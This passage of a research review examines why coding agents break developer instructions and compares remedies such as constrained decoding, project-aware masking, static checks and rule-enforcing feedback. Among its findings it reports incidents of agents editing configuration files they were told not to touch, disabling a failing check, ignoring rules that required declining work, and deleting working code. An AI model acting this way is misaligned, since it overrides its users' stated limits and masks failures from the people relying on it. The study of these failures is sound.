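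That figure understates the effect because the overall score includes the rules that opposed the default, which made up slightly more than half of the verdicts. The average gap between those rules and the rest is about 12 points (5.8 ÷ 0.48). This supports the view that defaults matter in long tasks as well as in single answers. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, because another model judged most of the results and the researchers chose tasks partly because the first models they tried scored differently on them.

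### Constraints on the work as well as the code

Developers also give agents instructions about how to work, such as which commands to avoid and when to run the tests. Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, derived ten types of constraint from developers' requests to coding agents, then used a model to write 2,836 constraints for 358 tasks from real software projects. The table gives average compliance for seven models, each run with two open-source agent programs, OpenCode and Cline, which supply the tools and prompts.

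| Type of constraint | Example | Number | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies and build | Add no unapproved library | 49 | 72.4 |
| Security | Do not run a dangerous command | 49 | 68.7 |
| Scope of changes | Edit files in one directory only | 518 | 66.6 |
| Code style | Follow a naming convention | 223 | 65.7 |
| Implementation | Import, or do not import, a named module | 283 | 63.9 |
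| Environment | Keep the code compatible with a given system | 70 | 63.2 |
| Testing | Add a test for the bug | 530 | 56.6 |
| Tool use | Run a tool with a required option | 371 | 55.7 |
| Workflow | Reproduce the bug before fixing it | 512 | 50.1 |
| Reporting | List the commands that the agent ran | 231 | 41.0 |

The instruction types with the highest compliance contain many prohibitions and limits, which an agent can often satisfy by doing nothing. Reporting and workflow instructions require extra steps. Huang and colleagues also found that failures were concentrated on rules that require an action. Neither result suggests that prohibitions are especially hard to follow in long tasks, though some in the table may concern things the agents would not have done anyway.

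Some constraints in the benchmark were linked. Agents had to satisfy two together, carry them out in a given order, or, if they conflicted, uphold the one the instruction prioritised, even if they broke the other. Average compliance was 64.0 per cent for priorities, 58.1 per cent for joint requirements and 46.7 per cent for ordered steps. An agent told to reproduce a bug before editing the code could do both and still fail because it had edited first.

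The table below compares several of the systems. "Whole list" is the share of tasks in which an agent satisfied every constraint and every link.

| Model and agent program | Single constraints (%) | Linked constraints (%) | Whole list (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Cline | 70.1 | 63.7 | 19.0 | 43.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenCode | 68.9 | 63.4 | 12.3 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5.4, Cline | 64.3 | 60.9 | 12.0 | 36.9 |
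| GPT-5.4-Mini, OpenCode | 60.1 | 51.1 | 7.3 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, Cline | 32.4 | 23.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |

Claude Opus 4.8 passed 69.0 per cent of all items, and tasks had 9.6 items on average. If the items were independent and equally difficult, it would have passed every item in only about 3 per cent of tasks (0.69^9.6). It passed every item in 19.0 per cent, which suggests that failures cluster in particular tasks, although tasks with short lists also raise the figure. The true success rate may be slightly higher, because the whole-list score counts a lower-priority constraint as failed even when the agent was right to sacrifice it.

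GPT-5.4-Mini's compliance with single constraints was almost twice as high in OpenCode as in Cline, which shows that compliance depends on the coding tool as well as the model. Many of the results were judged by a model, which agreed with human engineers on 89.4 per cent of a sample but tended to be more lenient than they were when an agent had met only part of a requirement.

### Competition among instructions

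Artificial tests give the clearest evidence that instructions compete. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that in 2025 Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 keywords in one text. The strongest models did well up to a certain number of keywords, but their compliance fell sharply beyond that.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) estimates such a limit for GPT-4o mini, a small, old model. The model had to replace words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules. It could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95 per cent of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when the text had the highest density of words to replace. The number of rules a model can handle thus depends on how often they apply.

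The effect of instructions can also depend on how they combine, not just how many there are. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) varied the required output format, the role assigned to the model and the urgency of the request. Some requirements that were harmless alone greatly reduced code quality when combined. The GPT-4.1 models resisted this effect at both sizes tested.

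In McMillan's coding sessions, a longer instruction file had no detectable effect on compliance, which was 60.0 per cent with a 25-line file and 64.0 per cent with a 500-line file. This is compatible with the keyword test results if compliance depends on how many rules apply to the same piece of code. A keyword test applies every rule to one text, whereas most lines in a project's instruction file are unrelated to a comment at the top of a function.

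### What declined in the constraint-decay study

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, added requirements to a coding task step by step. In 80 tasks, agents had to build the server for a blogging site from nothing. The API contract was always the same: it specified 19 operations, such as posting an article or deleting a comment, and 291 automatic checks tested the result. Every task named one of eight web frameworks, which are libraries for building servers. The researchers then added up to three kinds of requirement:

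- an architecture that divides the code into four layers, with limits on which layer may import from which
- a particular database, either PostgreSQL or SQLite
- a particular library for translating between program objects and database records, known as an object-relational mapper (ORM)

The table shows the percentage of checks that the servers passed. Mini-SWE-Agent is a minimal agent program, and OpenHands has more tools. The last three rows come from a subset of 16 tasks.

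| Model and agent program | Framework only | One addition | Two additions | Three additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Mini-SWE-Agent | 51.7 | 46.8 | 27.1 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 65.8 | 63.2 | 56.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4 | 66.4 | 52.6 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands | 73.0 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 27.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 |
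| Kimi-K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4 | 70.9 | 62.9 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 |

Pass rates fell by an average of 30 percentage points among the eight combinations that passed more than half the checks at the start. The decline was not always steady. GPT-5.2 did much better with three additions than with two, and the researchers suggest that naming the ORM made the task less ambiguous.

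The main problem in "constraint decay" was that the agents' programs stopped working, not that agents increasingly broke the rules, as the name can suggest. A server that violated a requirement scored zero, but even without this penalty the average fall was 28 points. In a sample of 194 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next, only 1 per cent failed mainly because of a violation. However, the tests for violations were simple. An agent could have passed the ORM test by importing the library while still writing its database queries by hand.

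Some requirements also made the job harder. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered the score by an average of 19.3 points, SQLite by 14.3 and the architecture by 9.1, while requiring either of the two ORMs had almost no measurable effect. An agent without a database requirement could choose a simpler way to store the data. The decline is therefore weak evidence that the number of instructions was the cause.

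The choice of framework mattered about as much as the additions. Averaged over three models and all levels, agents passed 51.4 per cent of the checks with Express, 50.7 with Koa and 49.3 with Flask. They passed 38.4 per cent with aiohttp, 31.7 with Fastify, 25.4 with Django, 24.2 with FastAPI and 18.5 with Hono. Dente and colleagues attribute the low scores of Django and FastAPI to behaviour that these frameworks apply without a visible line of code. They suspect that Hono needs a setup step that appears too rarely in training data.

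These results fit the earlier suggestion that a model may make more mistakes when it switches from its usual library to another. Half of MiniMax-M2.5's logic errors in the sampled runs occurred because Fastify rejects certain requests with an empty body. The model may have carried over a habit from a framework that accepts them, but the researchers did not trace the source.

They also tested 20 tasks in which agents had to restore a missing feature to a project that already had a layered architecture, PostgreSQL and an ORM. GPT-5.2 solved 55 per cent of these with OpenHands and 50 per cent with Mini-SWE-Agent, and no other model reached 50 per cent. Agents therefore had difficulty with existing projects as well as new ones, although these tasks had no unconstrained version for comparison.

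### Distance from the instruction

Earlier research on long texts found that models retrieve information best from the beginning or end and worst from the middle. McMillan looked for the same pattern in a 250-line instruction file. Compliance was 67.7 per cent when the rule was on line 2, 64.0 per cent when it was in the middle and 61.8 per cent when it was on the last line. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about six percentage points.

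Moving a rule within a file changes its distance from the code only slightly compared with the thousands of tokens an agent may read and write during a session. The decline in compliance from one function to the next is more relevant. It is consistent with an instruction losing influence with distance, but it could also have other causes. Agents tended to write different kinds of file at different stages of a session, and each function without the comment gave the model an example of non-compliant code. An experiment could separate these explanations by inserting unrelated text between the instruction and an otherwise identical task.

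Zhu and colleagues used a model to classify failures, and it attributed 38.2 per cent of them to constraints the agent had not noticed and 21.9 per cent to constraints the agent had given too little priority. These labels fit a loss of attention over a long session, but the model guessed them from the agent's visible behaviour. An agent that noticed a rule and ignored it without comment could look exactly like one that had overlooked it.

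Where an instruction appears may matter more when two instructions conflict. In a small experiment on nine models, Huang and colleagues found that system prompts, project files and user requests usually prevailed over descriptions of tools and skills. This order of precedence did not match their positions in the prompt, so distance alone can't explain it. An instruction's source or apparent authority may matter more than its distance.

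A contradiction between files doesn't always lower compliance, however. In some of McMillan's sessions, a second file told the agent not to put comments inside functions. Compliance with the `// @tracked` rule was 64.1 per cent with the contradiction and 63.7 per cent without it.

### Existing code that uses the forbidden pattern

A repository full of pandas code gives the model many examples of what the user now wants to avoid, which could strongly influence its output. In Wang and colleagues' tests of the deprecated functions discussed earlier, models used these functions far more often when the surrounding code already did. But the prompts didn't tell the models to avoid them, so the tests don't show whether such an instruction would outweigh the influence of the surrounding code.

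The sidebar task offers some evidence about a direct conflict between an instruction and existing code. It was the only one of McMillan's five tasks that mainly involved changing existing code, and compliance was 26 points lower than on the analytics page, which required about as many functions. The old functions had no `// @tracked` comment, so the agent may have matched their style. Compliance was also 11 points lower in a second, larger project. But each of these is a single comparison, between tasks or projects that differ in many other ways, and McMillan warns against generalizing from the sidebar result.

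Instructions can also override existing code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents may follow an outdated instruction file when the code contradicts it. To measure how existing code affects compliance with a ban, a researcher could make two versions of the same project, one written with pandas and one with Polars, and give the agent the same new task and the same ban in both.

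### Training that rewards working code

Training that rewards only correct output gives a model no reason to give up a forbidden shortcut. The strongest sign of a bias toward producing code comes from rules that tell an agent not to do the task at all, because the agent cannot both obey them and produce the code. Some open-source projects, for example, refuse contributions written by AI. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four models on such rules. Tsuchida and colleagues report that none of the models ever obeyed a rule that required it to decline the work, even when the prompt quoted the rule.

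Individual incidents also show that agents sometimes put finishing the task above the user's conditions. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes an agent that changed a project's core configuration files after a user had told it not to modify any existing code, and the system then failed to start. Another agent removed an error by disabling the check that had caused it. These incidents don't show how often agents do this or whether training is responsible.

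The ANCHOR results are harder to reconcile with a simple trade-off between working code and compliance. Systems that solved more tasks also tended to satisfy more constraints, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean the same order on both measures). Adding the constraints changed the share of tasks solved by less than one percentage point on average, though Zhu and colleagues point out that the agents may have ignored the constraints that got in their way. Still, the correlation suggests that whatever makes a model better at programming does not usually make it less compliant.

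Training for reasoning is a more direct test, since developers often reward a model for reaching the correct answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, using both worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Both methods improved the models' reasoning, but neither improved their ability to follow instructions, and the paper concludes that such training can weaken it. These results on mathematics may not apply to models trained on code.

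Reasoning before an answer can also help or hurt, regardless of how the model was trained. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models, including Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, and found that written reasoning could make them worse at following simple instructions, such as a minimum length. But in the Taboo experiments described earlier, reasoning made gpt-oss-20b much better at obeying a ban. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, combined requirements did little harm to o3-mini, a reasoning model, and a required output format even improved its code.

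*ReasonIF* (2025) reports that open models followed instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to use, less than 25 per cent of the time, and even less often on harder problems. This is weak evidence about the finished code, because a model can ignore an instruction while it reasons and still follow one in its answer. To test the training explanation directly, researchers could train two copies of one coding model on the same tasks, rewarding one for passing the tests and the other for passing them without breaking the user's instructions.

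## What reduces the errors and what that reveals about their causes

Remedies can test explanations for these errors. If a model writes an outdated argument name because the new one wasn't in its training data, giving it the documentation should fix the error. Blocking the old name in software should be enough if the model has learned both names but is more likely to produce the old one. But most remedies change several things at once, so their results are rarely conclusive. For example, documentation helped in the experiments on library changes, but it also repeated the new name several times, and the repetition may have contributed to the improvement.

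### Rewording the instruction

A user who doesn't want a model to use pandas can write "use Polars" instead of "do not use pandas". Anthropic has recommended this kind of change for its Claude 4 models, according to *Claude 4 Prompt Engineering Best Practices*, a blog post that restates the company's guide. The post's example replaces a ban on Markdown formatting with a sentence describing what the response should be. The company's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and begins with differences between individual models, so advice for Claude 4 may not suit every later model.

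The older advice still includes some prohibitions. The blog post also recommends giving reasons, and its improved example still tells the model never to use ellipses, because a speech program will read the text aloud. A sample prompt in Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* pairs a ban with an alternative, telling the model not to hard-code values but to implement the actual logic.

No controlled test seems to have compared "do not use pandas" with "use Polars" on the same coding tasks. The closest is Tsuchida and colleagues' experiment with the `# @tracked` comment, in which the advantage of positive wording varied between models. Giving a reason made no clear difference for Claude Opus 5, lowered compliance for Claude Sonnet 5 and raised it for gpt-oss-120b.

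Even a clear success for "use Polars" would be hard to interpret, because the new wording removes the word "not", removes a name that might prime the model, and supplies an alternative. Researchers could separate these effects by testing a third version, "Do not use pandas; use Polars". If it worked as well as "use Polars" alone, the alternative would explain the gain, and the negation and the forbidden name would have done little harm.

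*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two coding agents on projects whose instruction files contradicted the existing code. Adding one sentence in favour of the code raised the share of choices that matched the code from 7.5 to 94.4 per cent for Claude Code and from 0.8 to 88.3 per cent for Codex CLI. The agents were already able to follow the code but had given priority to the file.

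### Blocking invalid names

Constrained decoding changes how the surrounding software picks tokens and leaves the prompt unchanged. At each step, a program called a constrainer works out which tokens could still lead to a valid name. In a process called masking, the software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Masking could prevent `ascending` in a call to the Polars method `sort` if the constrainer knew the table was a Polars table.

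A mask guarantees a valid name but can lead the model to a worse one. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch 2.0, in which a model had to compute the rank of a matrix (the number of independent rows). The function for this, formerly `torch.matrix_rank`, is now `torch.linalg.matrix_rank`. The table shows the probabilities of three names with and without a mask. The last column removes only `matrix_rank` and rescales the remaining unmasked probabilities.

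| Name after `torch.` | Valid? | Without a mask (%) | With a mask (%) | Rescaled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | No | 57.44 | 0 | 0 |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | Yes | 19.21 | 20.12 | about 45 |
| `matrix_power` | Yes | 0.20 | 57.70 | about 0.5 |

The masked model's first choice, `matrix_power`, multiplies a matrix by itself and is unrelated to rank. The model chooses it because the mask works one token at a time. The model first writes `matrix`, with a probability of 60.46 per cent, and the mask allows this because several valid names begin that way. After `matrix_`, the model gives `rank` a probability of 99.59 per cent, but the mask blocks it. The model can't go back and write `linalg`, so it must pick from continuations to which it gave very low probabilities.

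An undistorted method would preserve the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid pieces of code, *s* and *s*′:

P(*s* | valid) ÷ P(*s*′ | valid) = P(*s*) ÷ P(*s*′)

Without a mask, `linalg.matrix_rank` was 96 times as probable as `matrix_power`. With the mask, it was only about a third as probable.

AdapTrack corrects this by backtracking. Once the constrainer has ruled out `matrix_rank`, AdapTrack recalculates the probability of `matrix` as the first token, which falls from 60.46 per cent to 0.55 per cent. It then keeps `matrix` with a probability of 0.55 ÷ 60.46, or about 0.9 per cent, and otherwise chooses another first token, such as the `l` of `linalg`. If the blocked continuation had been unlikely, AdapTrack would nearly always have kept `matrix`.

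Li and colleagues tested the method on 419 functions from version 1 of TensorFlow, which version 2 still offers under the longer prefix `tf.compat.v1`. The prompt named the function, but only the constrainer was given the version. They also tested the method on 1,000 GitHub files that contain such calls. The table shows how often the first attempt exactly matched the right call. The results for the named functions use version 2.

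| Model | Named functions: no mask (%) | Mask (%) | AdapTrack (%) | GitHub files: no mask (%) | Mask (%) | AdapTrack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.2 | 18.4 | 54.9 | 21.7 | 35.6 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 6.0 | 11.0 | 50.6 | 18.9 | 31.1 | 41.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 1.7 | 10.3 | 45.4 | 15.9 | 29.8 | 41.4 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 11.9 | 21.2 | 60.9 | 19.6 | 34.4 | 46.8 |

AdapTrack doesn't teach a model any names, so the gains show that the model often had the correct call among its options but ranked an invalid one higher. The test on named functions exaggerates how often this happens, because the prompt contained most of the answer and the model only had to find the prefix. On the GitHub files, every model still got more than half of the calls wrong with AdapTrack, so blocking bad names was often not enough. All four models are small and old, although larger versions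 of Qwen2.5-Coder, up to 32 billion weights, also benefited.

The distortion also affects ordinary programming. On general TypeScript tasks, a mask that enforced correct types lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's score from 65.4 to 64.2 per cent, while AdapTrack raised it to 69.2.

### Restricting calls to what the project contains

Functions from the user's own project are harder for a model than those of a public library, because the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on 200 calls from a Huawei project. The models got 12.75 per cent of the calls to outside libraries wrong and 85.25 per cent of the calls to the project's own functions. When the prompt listed valid functions, they still got 44 per cent of the project calls wrong.

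The researchers' remedy, MARIN, analyses the project to find the files that the current file imports, the functions that the unfinished code calls, and the methods that are valid where the model must write. It adds this information to the prompt, then arranges the valid names in a tree of tokens and masks all tokens outside the tree so that the model can't choose them. It also checks whether the chosen method takes arguments.

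In one example, a Java program had to check whether a simulated agent would react to an event. The correct method was `willReact()`. CodeLlama-7B, given similar code from the project, wrote `getReact()`, which does not exist. The class does have a `setReact` method, and Java programmers conventionally pair `set` methods with `get` methods, so the model probably inferred the name from that convention.

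A mask alone might not have helped here, because the class also has a method called `getCurrentActivity`. The mask would have allowed `get` and could then have forced the wrong method, as it did with `matrix_power`. MARIN avoided this because its fuller prompt raised the probability of `will` as the first token to about 99 per cent.

Chen and colleagues tested six models on 416 calls from 98 recent Java projects. The table shows the average share of calls they counted as hallucinated.

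| Position of the call | Unfinished function only (%) | With similar code from the project (%) | MARIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the function | 69.7 | 55.9 | 17.3 |
| Second half | 66.7 | 54.5 | 12.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the prompt. Without the mask, MARIN's error rates were about 12 percentage points higher, so the information added to the prompt accounts for a reduction of just over 40 points. Most of these errors therefore seem to have occurred because the model lacked information about the project. In a smaller group of errors, the model had the information and still wrote something else.

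The researchers' measure probably overstates the number of invented calls. In every result, the hallucination rate and the share of calls with the developer's method name add up to about 100 to 104 per cent. This suggests that the measure counted nearly any other method name as a hallucination, even if the method existed. That would also explain why the rate was still 12 to 17 per cent with a mask that permits only valid names.

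### Checking the finished code

Static analysis tools examine a program without running it. Two common ones for Python, Mypy and Pyright, infer the type of each variable and compare each call with the library's declared signatures. They should easily catch the error in `df.sort("price", ascending=False)` if they can identify `df` as a Polars table.

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested static analysis tools on code from six old or small models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen3 8B. Between 8.1 and 40 per cent of the models' answers used library features that don't exist. The tools flagged 14 to 85 per cent of these errors, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

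A tool can flag a faulty program for the wrong reason, so the researchers examined 600 of the errors by hand. They also judged which ones a better static tool could catch. The table shows the results for Mypy and Pyright together on three sets of Python tasks.

| Tasks | Flagged (%) | Flagged for the right reason (%) | Possible to catch (%) | Impossible to catch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 77.0 | 23.0 |
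| Odex | 19.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 | 29.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0 | 10.0 | 48.5 | 51.5 |

The current tools miss some errors because the declared signatures lack detail. For example, NumPy's `random.choice` needs a one-dimensional list, but its type declaration doesn't specify the number of dimensions, so neither tool reported an error when a model passed a list of pairs.

The causes of the errors also help explain the low detection rates. Only 6 to 15 per cent of them involved a plain conflict with the library's definitions. Another 34 to 57 per cent arose from how data or control moved through the program. For example, selecting one column of a table returns a different type of object from selecting two. In Odex and BigCodeBench, more than a third came from ambiguous tasks. The researchers identified library errors by the type of error message, so their sample includes many mistakes that have little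 to do with invented names or carry-over.

Error reports didn't help much with repairs. When o3-mini, an OpenAI model, used Pyright's report to repair GPT-4's programs for DS-1000, the share that ran rose from 76.8 to 82.1 per cent, but the share that were correct rose only from 47.7 to 48.7 per cent. o3-mini did slightly better when it looked for the errors itself. A report that an argument is invalid doesn't necessarily identify the right one. The repair system that Majdoub and colleagues tested also supplied documentation, and most of the system's benefit came from that documentation.

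Miranda-Pena and colleagues also built a mask from the libraries' documentation. On Odex, it reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers with library errors from 6 to 4.4 per cent, but the share of correct answers fell from 33.2 to 28.3 per cent. In an example from another set of tasks, a model asked to draw a horizontal plot used the argument `use_line_collection`. The researchers call this argument imaginary, but older versions of the plotting library Matplotlib accepted it, so the call was outdated. With the mask, the model used only valid arguments but left out the one that would have made the plot horizontal.

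### Turning instructions into checks

Automatic checks can also enforce a user's instructions. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that reads a project's `AGENTS.md` file and uses language models to write a small checking program for each rule. Some programs stop forbidden commands before they run. Others search the code for forbidden patterns or trace which parts of the project import which. When a check fails, the agent receives a message identifying the rule and the breach, and can try again up to five times.

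Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 tasks from 12 Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the coding model. A language model wrote the instruction files from the developers' guides and settings. With ContextCov, 88.3 per cent of the final patches (sets of code changes) had no detected breach of the instructions, compared with 67.0 per cent when the agent had only the instruction file. The figure was 50.3 per cent when another model reviewed the patches and gave feedback in ordinary language.

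This comparison favours ContextCov because the checks that guided the agent also produced the scores. A reviewing model also assessed the patches, and found no fault in 30.1 per cent of those written with ContextCov, almost the same as the 29.2 per cent for those written with the instruction file alone. The reviewer may have flagged problems that the checks didn't cover, but the 88.3 per cent figure is better evidence that agents can satisfy ContextCov's checks than that they did what the instructions meant.

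The agent had the rules in its context from the start, so the feedback messages must have produced the improvement. It needed only 1.67 rounds of feedback on average, which suggests it could follow most of the rules but had overlooked them or given them too little priority. Each message repeated the rule just after the agent had written the code, so the experiment can't show whether the agent had lost track of the rule or ignored it.

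The remaining breaches all concerned patterns in the code, not forbidden commands or forbidden dependencies between parts of the project. Commands and dependencies have definite names that a program can search for. For example, a check can enforce "do not use pandas" by searching for `import pandas`, `from pandas` and `to_pandas()`, but there is no such list for "do not write pandas-style code".

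Some style rules are precise enough for a program to check, such as the requirement in Microsoft's instructions for its editor VS Code to write `event => …` instead of `(event) => …`. The same file forbids using another component's storage keys just to make changes to that component. A program can't easily determine which component owns a key or why the code uses it, so ContextCov gives such rules to a language model, which can issue a warning but can't block the code. In the 12 test projects, 93 of the 788 checks were of this type.

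### Training on an unfamiliar library

Training can change what a model writes by default, but documentation in the prompt cannot. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches using `ndonnx` and `numba-cuda`, the recent libraries where DeepSeek-V3 had failed most tasks even with accurate documentation.

In their method, PriCoder, a model writes its own training examples. It first receives descriptions of one to five functions and writes a programming task with a solution. It then combines two or three earlier examples into a more complex one. PriCoder discards an example if the code has a syntax error or fails its tests, or if a model acting as a judge rejects it. The researchers trained each model on about 20,000 of the remaining examples for `ndonnx` and 6,000 for `numba-cuda`.

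The table shows the percentage of tasks that three small models solved on the first attempt. The documentation covered every function that a task required.

| Model and library | No help | Documentation | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, `ndonnx` | 20.4 | 38.1 | 48.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, `ndonnx` | 23.4 | 52.6 | 48.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, `ndonnx` | 15.9 | 30.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
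| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, `numba-cuda` | 10.6 | 18.0 | 24.1 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, `numba-cuda` | 16.0 | 25.0 | 35.6 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, `numba-cuda` | 8.1 | 13.1 | 23.6 | 27.8 |

Training worked better than documentation in five of the six cases, and combining the two always worked best. Users rarely have documentation this well matched to the task. The three search methods in the study found 4 to 23 per cent of the required functions, and the pages they returned sometimes lowered a model's score. For example, the simplest method reduced DeepSeek-Coder's score on `ndonnx` from 20.4 to 15.0 per cent.

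The researchers also counted particular errors. These are the averages for the three models on `ndonnx`:

| Measure | No help (%) | Documentation (%) | Training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to functions that don't exist | 26.3 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Calls that break the signature | 5.1 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Required functions that the model used | 21.1 | 46.9 | 62.2 |

Documentation almost eliminated invented functions, so most of them probably resulted from missing information. The models were also told that the listed functions were the only ones needed, which would have discouraged them from using others. But even with the documentation, they used fewer than half of the functions they needed. Training raised that share considerably, although each model trained on examples it had written itself from the library's descriptions. The training therefore added few new facts and mainly gave the models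 practice in using the functions together.

These results support the idea that a model's habits affect its code even when the right information is available. They don't show whether those habits came from a similar library such as NumPy, because the researchers didn't trace the source of the wrong calls. PriCoder also wasn't designed to make models follow instructions not to use certain APIs.

Training a model on a library harmed its general programming less than adding the library's documentation to every prompt. After training on `numba-cuda`, Qwen2.5-Coder's score on HumanEval, a set of general Python tasks, fell from 85.4 to 84.0 per cent. When a search tool instead added pages about `numba-cuda` to every prompt, the score fell to between 53 and 59 per cent. For example, when Llama 3.1 was given these pages and asked to check whether a dictionary's keys were all lower case or all upper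 case, it wrote code for a graphics processor and failed every test.

### False alarms, delays and missed purposes

Automatic checks can reject good code. Human annotators reviewed 384 of the breaches that ContextCov's checks had reported in existing code and agreed with 82.8 per cent of them, so about one in six was a false alarm. ContextCov deliberately interprets unclear rules strictly. For example, it treats "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing JavaScript packages) as a ban on its rivals npm, yarn and bun throughout the project. False alarms were more common with Pyright, as only 34 per cent of the GPT-4 programs it flagged on BigCodeBench failed.

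The delays vary widely. MARIN added about 0.02 seconds per call, and AdapTrack ran the model 20 to 60 per cent more often than an ordinary mask did. The mask that Miranda-Pena and colleagues built from documentation raised the average response time from 22.3 to 34.8 seconds. ContextCov raised the average time per task from 328 to 422 seconds. Training takes place before the user makes a request, but its benefits may not last. If the library's developers later rename a function, the model will have been trained to write the old name.

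Code can also pass every check and still fail to do its job, which the checks don't test. Of the 265 patches in which ContextCov found no breach, 109 failed the projects' own tests. The checks probably didn't cause these failures, since the agent solved slightly more tasks with ContextCov than without it (57.3 compared with 53.0 per cent).

Following instructions strictly can break working code. In the study of outdated instruction files, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs without the added sentence. These runs removed a median of 198 lines, and the projects' original tests then failed in 17 of the 20. In one project, the file specified plain text constants where the code used a fixed set of named values called `Column`. After the agent replaced it, the tests could no longer import `Column`. An automatic check based on that file would have approved the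 new code and rejected the version that worked.
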